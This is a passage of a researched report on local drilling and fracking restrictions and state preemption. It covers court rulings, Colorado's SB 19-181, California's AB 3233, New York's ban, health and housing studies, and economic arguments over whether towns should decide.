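| Form | What it forbids | How it has fared | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total ban | All drilling or fracking in the territory | Stood in New York; lost in Colorado and West Virginia courts; Texas and Oklahoma forbid it by statute | Its text shows the conflict with state law, and it attracts the legislature |
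| Pause | The same, for a fixed time | Fort Collins's five-year pause lost | It lasts too long |
| Setback | Wells near homes and other protected places | Texas and Oklahoma allow reasonable ones; Cecil's remains in dispute | It covers all the land, or companies already hold permits |
| Zoning by district | Wells in some districts | Stands in Pennsylvania and New York; lost in Louisiana | State law reserves the choice of location |
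| Case-by-case approval | Sites that fail stated criteria | Weirton, West Virginia, won on preemption in 2026; Munroe Falls, Ohio, lost | It duplicates the state's permit |
| Operating conditions | Particular nuisances, such as noise or night traffic | Some of the town of Frederick's rules stood in Colorado; Norman's insurance rule fell | The state already regulates the subject, or a statute leaves it off the list |

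Weirton's case shows how much the form of a local restriction can matter within one state. Morgantown and Fayette County passed bans and lost in court. Weirton passed no ban, but in October 2021 its zoning board refused SWN Production a conditional use permit for a pad with as many as fourteen wells on about 300 acres. The board found the company's traffic forecasts unreliable, noted that the application did not address the effect on the aquifer, and concluded that the wells would discourage commercial development next door.

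SWN argued that only the state could regulate the environmental effects of gas drilling, and an intermediate appeals court agreed in 2023. The state's highest court reversed that decision in June 2026. It found no more than "an incidental overlap" between the state's authority and the city's power over land use, according to the Weirton Daily Times' *Supreme Court rules in Weirton gas drilling case* (2026). Two of the board's three reasons, traffic and neighboring development, are traditional zoning concerns that a state drilling permit does not settle. The third, the aquifer, was riskier because the state's environmental department regulates the threat to groundwater.

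Case-by-case approval burdens both residents, who must fight each application, and companies, which cannot know in advance where they may drill. A board that refuses every site for similar reasons has in effect adopted a ban, and a court could recognize this from the record. Operating conditions are easier to defend in most states, but they only make wells quieter, which does not satisfy residents who want no wells.

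### Who pays for minerals that nobody may drill

A restriction that survives preemption can still cost the town money if it amounts to a taking of the owner's minerals. The U.S. Supreme Court first held that a regulation could go far enough to be a taking in *Pennsylvania Coal v. Mahon* (1922). The company had sold the surface and kept the coal, and a state law then stopped it from mining coal that held up the houses above.

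The main tests come from two later cases. Under *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), a government that removes all economically beneficial use of land must compensate the owner, unless nuisance law or other existing property law already prohibited the use. For smaller losses, courts apply *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978) and weigh the owner's loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action.

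Under these tests, the effect of a drilling ban depends on what the owner holds. A farmer who owns both the surface and the gas can still farm, so the loss is partial, but someone who owns only the gas may have nothing left. In *Miller Brothers v. Department of Natural Resources* (1994), Michigan's Court of Appeals held that the state had taken private oil and gas rights when it refused to allow drilling in a protected dune area.

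Towns have two main replies. One is that a company may be able to reach the gas with a long horizontal well from outside the boundary, so the minerals keep some of their value. This argument is stronger here than in a dispute over exclusionary zoning. The other is that drilling is a nuisance, as Denton argued, but it is hard to persuade a judge that a state-licensed activity was unlawful all along.

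The form of a rule affects the government's risk of owing compensation for a taking. In the Port Arthur case, the court rejected Thomas's takings claims because the truck limit was not a land use rule. Pauses also carry less risk than bans. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, though it suggested that courts should be wary of halts longer than a year. Even if a government repeals a rule that amounted to a taking, it can still owe compensation for the time the rule was in force.

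A town can reduce what it might owe by grandfathering, which lets existing wells and permit holders continue and so removes the claims of companies that have already spent the most. Owners of undrilled gas could still bring claims, and residents may find, as in Denton, that the wells they objected to are exempt.

A phase-out lets existing wells run for a set number of years so that their owners can recover their investment. Los Angeles gave its oil wells up to twenty years in a 2022 ordinance. A phase-out does not protect a city from preemption. A judge struck down the Los Angeles ordinance in 2024 because it conflicted with state law. In Pennsylvania, the state Supreme Court held in 1991 that a municipality may not force out a lawful existing business this way, so Cecil had little choice but to exempt Range's pads.

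A variance lets an owner ask for an exception when a rule would leave the property without a reasonable use. The town can then approve one carefully placed well instead of paying for the whole deposit. Courts also generally won't hear a takings claim until the town has made a final decision, so an owner who never applied for an available variance will often have the claim dismissed early. But owners must have a real chance of getting the exception. A clause that requires the board to allow as much drilling as the owner needs to keep a reasonable use of the minerals gives the town a much better defense than a waiver that any neighbor can block.

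## Preparing for the legislature's answer to a court ruling

Most preemption rulings interpret a statute, which the legislature can amend, so both winners and losers have to consider how long the result will last. Pennsylvania's towns were an exception in 2013 because their victory rested on the state constitution. Texas legislators overrode Denton's ban before any court had ruled on it. California's legislature undid the ruling against Monterey County in about fourteen months, and Colorado's undid most of the *Longmont* decision in just under three years. New York's towns won in June 2014, and within six months the state announced its own ban, which covered most of what they feared.

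### Colorado's voters reject a longer setback

Opponents of drilling in Colorado had lost in court, so they turned to the statewide ballot. A 2016 proposal for longer setbacks never qualified. In April 2017 gas from an abandoned pipeline seeped into a house in Firestone, north of Denver, and exploded, killing two people. Campaigners tried again, and Proposition 112 went to the voters in November 2018.

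The measure would have raised the minimum distance between new wells and homes from 500 feet to 2,500 feet. It also set that distance from streams, wetlands and playgrounds, so it would have limited drilling far beyond the suburbs. The state's oil and gas commission estimated that it would close 85 percent of Colorado's nonfederal surface land to drilling, The Colorado Sun reported. Opponents raised $42.3 million and local supporters about $1.3 million, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Colorado Prop. 112*.

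The measure lost 55 percent to 45 in the certified count on Ballotpedia's *Colorado Proposition 112* page. Weld County, which has the most drilling, voted 75 percent against it, while Boulder, Pitkin and San Miguel counties voted more than 70 percent in favor, according to OK Energy Today's *Colorado's oil and gas counties helped defeat Proposition 112* (2018). Weld's voters live near the wells, but many also depend on wages and royalties from drilling.

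The industry had won, but more than 1.1 million people had voted for a rule that would have closed most of the state to new wells, and campaigners could try again in 2020. On election night, outgoing Governor John Hickenlooper called for a compromise so that the two sides could stop spending tens of millions of dollars on ballot fights. Democrats won control of the state Senate in the same election and kept the House and the governorship.

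### What Senate Bill 19-181 changed

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 19-181* (2019), which Governor Jared Polis signed on April 16, 2019, began by changing the language the courts had relied on. In *Longmont*, the Colorado Supreme Court had found the state's interest in the drilling act's statement of purpose, which told the state to "foster" the "responsible, balanced development" of oil and gas, consistent with protecting public health and the environment. The bill replaced "foster" with "regulate" and required development to proceed "in a manner that protects" both. The drilling act still lets each pool produce up to its maximum efficient rate, subject to that protection. Oil and gas left in the ground no longer count as "waste" if the state commission decides that health or the environment requires leaving them there.

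The new wording also undid a decision the Colorado Supreme Court had made three months earlier. In a case brought by young climate activists, the court held in January 2019 that the commission did not have to make environmental protection a condition of drilling.

New York had made the same switch to "regulate" in 1978, long before the debate over fracking, but in 2014 the New York Court of Appeals gave more weight to the supersession clause. A purpose clause matters most where a statute does not mention local power, as in Colorado before 2019, because judges then have little other evidence of the state's intent. Anyone drafting a state law to displace or protect local rules should write the purpose clause with judges in mind.

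Other sections of the bill dealt with local power directly:

- **Siting.** Cities and counties may regulate the surface impacts of drilling, including where wells go. The list also covers noise, odor, traffic and insurance, the subject on which Norman, Oklahoma, lost.
- **A floor.** Under a section titled "No land use preemption", local rules may be "more protective or stricter than state requirements".
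- **Order of approval.** An operator that applies to the state to set up a drilling unit must show that the local government has ruled on the site, or that it does not regulate siting.
- **Enforcement.** Local governments may inspect sites, fine operators for leaks and spills, and charge fees to cover the cost.

The new order of approval changed the bargaining between cities and drillers. Before the law, Broomfield's mayor complained that if a city and a driller failed to agree, the driller could get state permits and start work anyway.

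Local governments may still regulate only surface impacts, and only "in a reasonable manner". An operator can ask for a technical review board after a local government's final decision, or after 210 days without a decision, but the local government may ignore the board's report. Kramer (2019), in *Springtime for Home Rule over Oil and Gas*, argues that courts will now mainly ask whether a local rule is reasonable, rather than whether it interferes with the state's scheme. He expects "reasonable" to be a low bar, because local land use decisions already could not be arbitrary. He had defended Longmont's ban, but the statute's text supports him on most local rules, though it is much less clear about bans.

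### The attempt to revive Longmont's ban

In August 2019 the citizen group Our Longmont and the advocacy group Colorado Rising asked the Boulder County District Court to reopen the case that had ended the city's ban, The Colorado Sun (2019) reported. They argued that the new law had removed the conflict on which the 2016 ruling was based. The court agreed to reopen the case, then reversed that decision. Judge Nancy Salomone found that a change in a statute was not an "extraordinary circumstance" that justified reopening a finished case, and that the group could file a new suit, according to OK Energy Today's *Colorado judge closes fracking ban case in Longmont* (2019). In November 2020 a Boulder district judge ruled against reinstating the ban, according to the headline of the Daily Camera's *Boulder District Judge rules against reinstating Longmont fracking ban* (2020). A trial court's ruling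 does not bind other Colorado courts.

Both sides had a plausible reading of the 2019 law. Joseph Salazar, the group's lawyer, said that a legislature that wanted to forbid bans would have said so, and the "stricter than state requirements" clause sets no upper limit on strictness. The Colorado Oil and Gas Association replied that Polis and the bill's sponsors had repeatedly said it did not allow bans. The text gives the industry a better argument than those statements do, because it lets local governments "regulate", and the state Supreme Court had held in 1992 that a home rule city could regulate drilling but not ban it completely. The legislature could have changed that rule by explicitly allowing bans, but it did not.

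An older Colorado law lets local governments control certain areas of state interest, including mineral areas. Until 2019 they needed the state commission's approval to use it for oil and gas, but the new law removed that requirement. Kramer thinks a local government might now also use the older law to prohibit drilling where it finds that extraction would cause "significant danger to public health and safety". Such a ban would need evidence of danger, which the courts had refused to consider in Longmont's case.

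### The state's own setback

The 2019 law also required the state commission to rewrite its rules. In November 2020 the commission raised the setback from 500 feet to 2,000 feet, with exceptions, Hart Energy reported. The new setback was 500 feet less than the one voters had rejected two years earlier, and it did not apply to streams or wetlands.

The Colorado Energy and Carbon Management Commission, which took that name in 2023, explains the rule in *The Outcomes of More Stringent and Strengthened Energy Regulations* (2026). Operators measure the distance from the edge of the well pad. A pad less than 2,000 feet from a school or child care center needs a variance, and nobody has asked for one. The commission may approve a pad that close to a home if the homeowner consents, the pad is part of an already approved area plan, all the wells and main equipment are more than 2,000 feet from the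 home, or the operator shows that its safeguards give "substantially equivalent" protection.

In the first major test, in March 2022, the commission voted 4–1 to reject Occidental Petroleum's plan to drill wells in Firestone about 800 feet from homes, Insurance Journal (2022) reported. The proposed site was near where the 2017 explosion happened.

| State approvals | 2015–2018 | 2022–2025 | Change |
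|---|---|---|---|
| Drilling locations | 1,966 | 353 | −82% |
| Locations within 2,000 feet of a home | 719 | 87 | −88% |
| Individual wells | 14,937 | 3,980 | −73% |

These figures do not isolate the effect of the setback, although the commission presents them as the result of its rules. Approvals fell everywhere, but they fell faster near homes, and the share of approved locations within 2,000 feet of homes dropped from 37 percent in the first period to 25 percent in the second. If approvals near homes had fallen only as fast as the rest, there would have been about 129 instead of 87. Oil prices, company mergers and a slower permit process could all explain part of the general decline.

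Earthjustice, the environmental law group that defended Dryden's ban in New York, judges the rule more harshly. Its *Polis Administration Gives Oil and Gas Industry Roadmap for Expanding Neighborhood Drilling* reports that half the new wells in 2022 and 2023 on the Front Range, the populated strip along the eastern edge of the Rockies, were within 2,000 feet of a home. Both sets of numbers can be right because Earthjustice counted wells that companies built, some of them probably on pads that predated the rule, while the commission counted new locations, each of which may hold dozens of wells. In 2024 the commission rejected its own staff's proposal for a stricter setback in poorer and more polluted communities.

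### What California gave back

California's legislature used the word "prohibit", which Colorado's had avoided. *Cal. Pub. Resources Code § 3106.1*, in force since January 2025, lets a local government pass an ordinance to "prohibit oil and gas operations or development in its jurisdiction", or to set limits that protect health, the climate or the environment better than state rules do.

AB 3233 responded to the Monterey ruling, which had left the choice of production methods to the state's oil and gas supervisor. Its new section applies "notwithstanding any other law" and despite any permit the supervisor has issued. By contrast, Fayette County, West Virginia, lost in court because a county could not cancel a state permit.

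Oil companies lobbied hard against the bill, according to Politico's *California Lawmakers Approve Bill to Give Local Governments More Authority* (2024). Lawyers who supported local control had earlier argued in a UCLA Emmett Institute memo that cities could already phase out drilling through zoning, since the Monterey ruling had left that question open, but that an amendment would save them from litigating it court by court. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in September 2024, after Monterey's voters had waited eight years (Monterey County Now, 2024). His office said the bill overrode the decisions against both Monterey County and Los Angeles (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2024).

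It is less certain that their measure came back into force, because the section lets a local government act by ordinance and the courts had already invalidated Measure Z's bans on new wells and wastewater injection. Longmont's campaigners spent more than a year trying to revive an old ban under a new statute, so a county that wants drilling to stop should pass its ban again. As of December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the section or on a ban adopted under it.

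Lawsuits over a separate California law, which bars new wells within 3,200 feet of homes, already show how county drilling bans are likely to be challenged. Several owners of mineral rights claim that the law violates their property rights, and the U.S. Justice Department sued in January 2026, claiming that the law would eliminate about a third of federally authorized oil and gas leases in the state, Sentinel Colorado reported. A state legislature can let a county ban drilling, but it cannot exempt the county from the federal Constitution's rule on takings or from federal law on federal leases.

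The politics of oil also shifted quickly. In 2025, with state officials worried about fuel supplies, California passed SB 237 to speed up permits for new wells in Kern County, the center of its oil industry. Kern had spent more than a decade revising its drilling ordinance and defending it in court, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Enacts SB 237 to Streamline New Oil Well Permits* (2025). The two laws can be reconciled, since AB 3233 helps counties that want less drilling and SB 237 helps a county that wants more. But a legislature worried about fuel prices could also narrow AB 3233.

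### How New York's ban overtook its towns

When the Court of Appeals upheld the Dryden and Middlefield bans in June 2014, the governor's executive orders had already halted high-volume fracking while state agencies studied it. That December, Governor Andrew Cuomo's administration announced that it would prohibit the practice. The health commissioner cited unresolved risks to public health. The environmental commissioner, Joseph Martens, said the risks outweighed the economic benefits, partly because so many towns had adopted bans or pauses. The ruling had therefore strengthened the case for the state ban.

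The state made the prohibition final in 2015, but a later governor could have started the process of lifting it. Republicans led the state Senate for most of that decade, with help from a group of breakaway Democrats. After Democrats won the chamber outright, the legislature wrote the ban into statute in 2020. In 2024 it extended the ban to fracking with carbon dioxide, after a company proposed using that method in place of water.

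The town bans still have some effect. The state's ban covers only certain kinds of fracking, while Dryden's zoning excludes all oil and gas production, including conventional wells. The zoning would become the main barrier again if the state lifted its ban. The state ban may also have protected the town bans, because gas companies had little reason to lobby for a law against them while they could not frack anywhere in New York.

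### When legislatures favor the towns

| State and year | What changed | Who held power | Position of the industry | Statewide ballot measures by petition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, 2015 | Statute forbade local bans | Republicans held the governorship and both chambers | Central to the state's economy | No |
| New York, 2014 | State banned high-volume fracking | Democratic governor, divided legislature | Held leases but had no high-volume wells to protect | No |
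| Colorado, 2019 | Statute widened local power | Democrats held the governorship and both chambers | Large, and concentrated in Weld County | Yes |
| California, 2024 | Statute let localities ban drilling | Democrats held the governorship and both chambers | Large, after decades of falling production | Yes |

Party control fits these outcomes best. In the three states that changed their statutes, one party held the governorship and both chambers, and the direction of the change varied with the party. New York's governor had a divided legislature and acted through his agencies. Four states are too few to prove a rule, but a city lawyer can usefully ask who would have to vote for a reversal and whether the next election could change those votes.

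The industry's strength explains less. Colorado's oil and gas business was worth $32 billion, according to the Sun, and was strong enough to defeat a ballot measure, yet it lost in the legislature five months later. It had more influence where it was the main employer than in the Denver suburbs, where legislators had to answer to voters who lived near wells. *Drilling It Down* (Jaffe, 2018) reports that in 2017 builders started 3,660 houses in nine suburbs north of Denver, and the state approved 1,330 drilling permits in the same area. But drilling had also reached the suburbs around Denton, and the Texas legislature sided with the industry, so suburban drilling creates the conflict but doesn't determine who wins it.

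Colorado's opponents of drilling could threaten to put measures on the statewide ballot. Even a failed measure cost the industry tens of millions of dollars, and legislators could offer local control as a way to avoid the next one. Texas voters cannot put a statute on the statewide ballot by petition, so after the legislature overrode Denton's voters, those voters could only ask the same legislature to change the law.

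### Whether preemption ended the conflict

Supporters of preemption often argue that a single state rule settles disputes, and Texas is their best case. James Bradbury, a lawyer who helped write Fort Worth's drilling ordinance, told Jaffe that there had been bitterness over House Bill 40 but that "virtually nothing has happened" since. He said this was because the existing ordinances were working and cities did not have to rewrite them. The statute may therefore have calmed disputes as much by leaving some local rules in place as by displacing others.

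In Colorado, preemption moved the conflict over drilling into negotiations, new local rules and a statewide ballot measure. After a court struck down Broomfield's fracking pause in 2014, the city added a chapter on oil and gas to its comprehensive plan and used it to negotiate with Extraction Oil & Gas. The company cut its proposal from 139 wells to 84 and accepted longer setbacks, and the council approved the deal 6–4 at a meeting that lasted seven and a half hours. Erie had relied on such agreements since 2012, but in 2017 problems at one company's sites led to more than 1,000 complaints to the state. Erie extended its public health code to cover odors, and the company sued. Thornton passed an ordinance with a 750-foot setback, and a court struck down the setback in April 2018. The ballot measure, Proposition 112, went to voters that November.

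Returning power to local governments did not end the fighting either. At the signing, Polis hoped that the state's "oil and gas wars" were over, The Colorado Sun reported. State regulators have since put two Front Range projects on hold, and the neighborhood group Save the Aurora Reservoir is fighting large well pads planned within a few miles of homes, according to Inside Climate News' *As Activists Mobilize Against Drilling, Oil and Gas Operators Sour on Colorado*. In 2025, the commission held 56 public hearings, which 13,731 people attended.

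Some newer disputes are between local governments. The company Extraction proposed a pad called Draco in Weld County, which requires a 500-foot setback, to reach minerals beneath Erie, which requires 2,000 feet. At least 70 homes and a school lie within 2,000 feet of the site, according to the Pagosa Daily Post's *Colorado Activists Making Headway Against Big Oil, Part Two*. Erie cannot enforce its setback outside its limits, so a longer setback in one town can lead a company to put its wells just outside the town and still drill beneath it. The 2019 law lets both governments choose a stricter rule, but it does not specify which government's choice should prevail when a well in one affects people in the other.

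## Judging whether one rule should replace many

Erie and Weld County are deadlocked over the Draco pad because the wells would sit in one place and many of the people they affect live in another. Economists use the term "spillover" for a cost or benefit that falls outside the place that made the decision. A town's drilling ban affects mineral owners who live elsewhere, and a town that welcomes wells at its boundary affects families on the other side. Whether one rule should replace many depends on facts the courts mostly did not examine, such as how far the harm from a well travels and who gets the money.

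### Three positions

Supporters of a single statewide rule worry most about mineral owners. Ritchie borrows from James Madison to describe them as a minority vulnerable to a local majority with its own interests. R Street's *Texas cities are losing control of fracking*, a commentary from a free-market think tank, conceded that cities are usually free to pass foolish laws. It argued that energy is different because Texas produced 36 percent of the country's crude oil at the time, and that local control "cannot be a pretext to justify taking private property". Supporters also point out that reservoirs cross town lines, and that a company drilling in twenty towns may have to learn twenty ordinances.

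Supporters of local control answer that the neighbors live with the trucks, the noise and the health risk, and that local officials know which roads and water wells are at stake. In *Governing Fracking from the Ground Up* (2015), Hannah Wiseman, then a law professor at Florida State University, adds that a boom town may build expensive roads and sewers for an influx of workers, who leave when gas prices drop. She also thinks residents have no meaningful way to voice their frustration when a state takes away all local authority.

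The third position, which Colorado adopted in 2019, is a floor, a state minimum that towns can exceed. Its supporters want the minimum to protect people in towns that depend on drilling or cannot afford to write an ordinance. Drillers dislike this approach because rules still differ from town to town.

Some proposals fall between these positions. Van de Biezenbos suggests that cities barred from writing their own drilling rules adopt the state's environmental rules as local law and enforce them. Companies would face the same standards across the state, but a city could act when a distant state agency did not.

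### How far the harm reaches

The best evidence on health comes from a study of more than 1.1 million Pennsylvania births between 2004 and 2013. The economists Janet Currie, Michael Greenstone and Katherine Meckel compared babies whose mothers lived near a well site with babies whose mothers lived farther away, before and after fracking began there. Babies born within about 0.6 miles (one kilometer) of a site were 25 percent more likely to weigh under 5.5 pounds, according to Princeton University's *Hydraulic Fracturing Negatively Impacts Infant Health* (2017). The effect was smaller out to two miles, with little or none beyond that.

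Science News' *Fracking linked to low birth weight in Pennsylvania babies* reported that about 1 in 14 babies born closest to the wells had a low birth weight, compared with 1 in 17 among those born three to fifteen kilometers away. If drilling explains the whole difference, that is roughly one extra underweight baby in every 80 births. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was air, water, chemicals on the site or traffic, which makes it hard to design a rule that removes the risk but still allows drilling.

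Other studies mostly find health problems near wells but differ on which ones. *The human health effects of unconventional oil and gas development (UOGD)*, a review of epidemiological research, lists a study of 10,496 births in Pennsylvania that found more premature babies but no effect on birth weight. According to *Perinatal Outcomes and Unconventional Natural Gas Operations in Southwest Pennsylvania*, McKenzie and colleagues found more congenital heart defects near wells in Colorado but also higher birth weights. The Pennsylvania study of 1.1 million births deserves more weight than these because of its size and its before-and-after comparison.

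Adults near wells also report more symptoms. In a 2012 survey of 492 Pennsylvania residents, people within a kilometer of a gas well reported an average of 3.3 symptoms, compared with 1.6 for people more than two kilometers away, according to the review *Critical evaluation of human health risks due to hydraulic fracturing in natural gas and petroleum production*. People who dislike a nearby well may notice and report more symptoms, so the survey is weaker evidence than birth records.

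These distances matter for choosing a level of government. The strongest effect on births extended about 3,300 feet, farther than Colorado's 2,000-foot setback or Cecil Township's 2,500 feet. A well can affect births up to two miles away, so one near a town line can affect births in the next town. Still, the harm to babies mainly concerns a town and its immediate neighbors, and a distant state capital has no special knowledge of it.

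The Local Solutions Support Center, which opposes preemption, cites the birth study as a sign that preemption may harm infants. The study measured distance from wells, not the effects of any law, so its results are relevant to preemption only where a local ban would have kept wells away.

House prices give a second measure, because buyers pay less for a house with a nuisance nearby. *The Housing Market Impacts of Shale Gas Development* (Muehlenbachs, Spiller and Timmins, 2015) found large losses for Pennsylvania homes on private well water and small gains for homes on piped water. NRDC's *Fracking Brings Steep Drops in Home Values in Some Neighborhoods*, a summary by an environmental group, puts the average loss at 13.9 percent for homes on well water within a kilometer of a shale well. *Housing Market Impacts of Unconventional Oil and Gas Development* (Krupnick and Echarte, 2017), a review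 of 16 studies, found losses of up to 26.6 percent for homes on well water within two kilometers.

Lease income complicates these figures. The American Economic Association notes that a signing payment from a driller is not included in the later sale price of the house, so a family whose house lost value may still have come out ahead. Western Colorado offers a cleaner test. Because of old homestead laws, many homeowners there don't own the minerals beneath their houses, so they receive no lease income. Prices of those houses fell about 35 percent when companies drilled within a mile. That drilling was unusually heavy, with about sixteen wells near the average house, so the figure is probably too high for a typical site.

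### What drilling counties gain

Counties with drilling differ from counties without it, so a simple comparison is misleading. In *The Local Economic and Welfare Consequences of Hydraulic Fracturing*, Bartik, Currie and colleagues (2017) instead used an index of the depth, thickness and maturity of shale, which they bought from a consulting firm. They compared counties in the top quarter of the index with other counties over the same shale, before and after fracking began.

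The published version, by Bartik and colleagues (2019), estimated that allowing fracking brought the average household in the high-potential counties a net gain of about $2,500 a year, or 4.9 percent of its income, after subtracting a loss in quality of life worth about $1,400 per household. Incomes rose by 3.3 to 6.1 percent and employment by 3.7 to 5.5 percent, according to the American Economic Association's *Weighing the impacts of fracking* (2019). The 2017 draft had put the net gain at $1,300 to $1,900.

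Nobody can observe a loss in quality of life directly, so the researchers inferred it from how few people moved in. If life in a county stays as pleasant as before and pay rises faster than local prices, newcomers should arrive in numbers. If few come, something must be putting them off. The 2017 draft expressed this, as a percentage of wage income, as

change in quality of life = *s* × population growth − (wage growth − *β* × growth in housing costs)

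Here *s* measures how reluctant people are to move, and *β* is the share of wages that households spend on housing and other things priced locally. The draft set *s* at 0.40 and *β* at 0.65. Population grew 2.7 percent, wages 7.5 percent and house prices 5.7 percent. The formula gives 0.40 × 2.7 − (7.5 − 0.65 × 5.7), or about −2.7 percent, which the draft valued at a loss of $964 per household. Using rents instead of house prices raised the loss to $1,582.

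The result is fair evidence that fracking doesn't simply impoverish the places that allow it, but it does less to settle who should decide. The $2,500 gain is an average across whole counties, while the harm to babies and house prices falls mostly within a mile or two of a well. Gains ranged from $11,700 a year in parts of North Dakota and Montana to about zero in some regions. Christopher Knittel, one of the economists, said that if he were a mayor he would worry about getting "a bad draw".

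Even in a county that gained, some households probably lost. The 2017 draft identifies two such groups: renters outside the labor force, who pay higher rents without earning more, and homeowners who do not own their mineral rights. It also assumes that the increase in income went to existing residents rather than better-paid newcomers.

The estimate also depends on what residents knew. Most of the data predate the large birth study, and Currie has said that the local benefits could shrink as home buyers learn of the health effects. The estimate covers only local effects, so it leaves out climate change and the cheaper gas that consumers elsewhere enjoyed. *Backyard Politics, National Policies*, an article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, treats that cheaper gas as a main benefit of the shale boom.

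### What local rules cost drillers

Almost everyone who argues for preemption complains about a patchwork of rules, as the Texas governor did when he signed House Bill 40. Direct measurements of what the patchwork costs drillers seem to be very scarce. Economists have studied wages, rents and birth weights near wells far more closely than the cost of complying with a second or third set of rules, so legislators who cite that cost are mostly relying on the industry's word.

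Indirect evidence suggests that drillers can bear the cost of detailed rules where the shale is good. Fort Worth had a long drilling ordinance that required environmental liability insurance, and Wiseman reports that the city had 1,895 producing gas wells in September 2014. That count doesn't show how many more wells the city would have had under lighter rules.

Kansal and Field describe how Boulder County, Colorado, offered operators two permit tracks. Operators who accepted stricter county standards would get faster approval, while the standard track was closer to the state's rules. Their choices would have shown whether faster approval was worth more to them than the extra rules cost, but the county then stopped processing applications until 2015.

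The cost of an outright ban is easier to reason about. The ban prevents production, so mineral owners lose royalties while it lasts. But the gas stays in the ground, and some of it may be reachable from outside the town, so some of the royalties are delayed rather than lost.

Preemption also does not always produce uniform rules. *Bringing a Gun to a Knife Fight* predicted that Texas ordinances would keep varying from city to city after House Bill 40. A state that wants to lower compliance costs could get much of the benefit by publishing a standard ordinance and letting towns fill in a few blanks for distances and hours.

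### David Spence's case for a local veto

David Spence, a professor at the University of Texas at Austin, made the best-known economic argument for letting towns ban fracking. In a 2014 opinion column, UT Austin News' *Resolving the State vs. Local Fracking Conflict*, he asked whether it is better to make many people in a state happy by permitting fracking, or a smaller number "deliriously happy" by keeping it out of their neighborhood. Counting only the number of people favors the state, but also counting how strongly they feel may favor the town. He thought logic could not settle the question.

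Mineral owners are outvoted in the town, as Ritchie says, but when the state decides, the neighbors of wells are outvoted instead. Moving the decision to a higher government therefore still leaves a minority on the losing side, though a different one.

Spence looked to bargaining for a solution. The economist Ronald Coase had observed that if bargaining cost nothing, it would not matter for efficiency who first held a right, because whoever valued it most would end up with it. But real bargaining is costly, and people cling to what they already have, a habit called status quo bias. Residents of a quiet town regard the quiet as theirs and are unlikely to raise money to pay a driller to stay away, while a driller who needs the town's permission has good reason to offer money. Spence would therefore give the town the right to refuse, and courts would uphold local bans against both preemption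 and takings claims.

He attached a condition that people who quote him often leave out. Towns must be able to share in the gains, by taxing minerals, receiving part of the state's revenue or taking payments from producers. Otherwise, they never have a reason to allow fracking.

Takings law can force a town to pay for its fracking ban, and Wiseman points out that such a rule works much like preemption. Oregon's voters once required governments to compensate owners for nearly every restriction on land use, and governments facing billions of dollars in claims essentially stopped regulating.

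Spence accepted that residents may exaggerate the danger and expected their estimates to improve with experience. Evidence from New York partly tests this view. In *No Fracking Way*, Cecot (2017) studied towns over the state's shale from 2010 to 2013, when more than a hundred adopted bans or pauses. Towns were more likely to ban fracking if their residents were more vulnerable to water contamination or if they had little history of drilling. The first finding suggests that towns understood their own risk, and it fits the house price evidence on well water. The second could mean either that towns unfamiliar with drilling were too fearful or that they had more to lose. Pauses followed residents' environmental and political preferences more closely.

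*The Political Economy of Local Fracking Bans* (Hall, Shultz and Stephenson, 2015) also found that a New York township's decision was related to its neighbors' decisions. Townships may have copied one another, or their decisions may be related because they share geology and water. If they did copy, the finding lends some support to the Colorado court's guess that bans spread.

### A town and a state do the sums

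An invented example shows why a town and its state can disagree when both are reasoning well. A company wants to drill in a town of 1,000 households, 200 of them near the site. Each nearby household would pay $3,000 a year to avoid the wells. The wells would generate $1 million a year in royalties, but residents own only a fifth of the minerals, and the other owners live elsewhere in the state. Local jobs and spending would be worth $150,000 a year to residents. The state would collect $250,000 a year in tax and spend it outside the town. The company's shareholders live outside the state, so neither government counts the company's profits.

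| Dollars per year | Town | Rest of the state | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royalties | 200,000 | 800,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Jobs and local spending | 150,000 | 0 | 150,000 |
| State tax | 0 | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| Harm to nearby households | −600,000 | 0 | −600,000 |
| **Net, no compensation** | **−250,000** | **1,050,000** | **800,000** |
| **Net, if the town receives 400,000** | **150,000** | **650,000** | **800,000** |

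Without compensation, the town should refuse the wells and the state should want them. The town gains $350,000 before counting the harm, so it comes out ahead only if the harm is below $1,750 for each of the 200 households. The state gains $1.4 million, so its limit is $7,000 per household. If the harm is between those two figures, the governments disagree, and if it is above $7,000, both should refuse.

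The $3,000 is a pessimistic estimate, equal to a 30 percent loss on a $200,000 house converted to a yearly amount at 5 percent. With the 13.9 percent average loss for Pennsylvania homes on well water, the harm would be $1,390 a year and this town would accept the wells without payment. Health effects that buyers don't know about would raise the figure.

Any payment to the town between $250,000 and $1,050,000 a year leaves both sides better off than a ban. The town could get the money by refusing to allow fracking until someone pays, as Spence suggests, or the state could override the town and pay it anyway. The total benefit is the same either way, but a town with no right to refuse has less leverage and has to trust the legislature to keep paying.

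It also matters who in the town receives the money. If the $400,000 goes to the treasury and cuts everyone's taxes equally, each household gets $400, and the 200 near the wells are still much worse off. The other 800 might vote for the wells even without payment, since they share in the jobs and royalties and bear none of the harm. The 200 would be in a similar position to the neighbors who sued Allegheny Township over its permissive zoning. Paying each of the 200 households $3,000 directly would cost $600,000, and the rest of the state would still be $450,000 ahead.

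If another 100 households just over the town line suffered the same harm, the state's net gain would fall to $500,000, but the town's own gain or loss would not change. A local veto does not protect those households, because the town that holds it may want the wells.

### Replies from Wiseman and Fershee

Wiseman largely agreed with Spence but thought he had made the bargaining look too easy. She asked whether a town would demand payment from every company that held a lease or hoped to, and whether the legislature would vote on a payment to each town. Small towns also need good information about long-term costs before they can name a price, and the companies know more than the towns do. She suggested model compensation schemes and better sharing of information to make bargaining easier.

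Her second objection is that the negotiation leaves out people whom fracking affects. A fracking accident in Pennsylvania polluted water that flows through Maryland, and companies sent Pennsylvania's wastewater to Ohio and West Virginia for disposal. A driller and a town council have no reason to consider people in those states. Wiseman wants state, regional and federal governments to have a say as well. The Susquehanna River Basin Commission, run jointly by several governments, already regulates frackers' water withdrawals from that river's watershed.

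She also thought Spence paid too much attention to bans. Dallas required tracers in fracking fluid so investigators could identify the source of any contamination. Garfield County, Colorado, wrote few rules but set up a committee to hear complaints and monitored the air around well sites. A statewide ban on local rules would have stopped experiments like Dallas's, which other governments might have copied.

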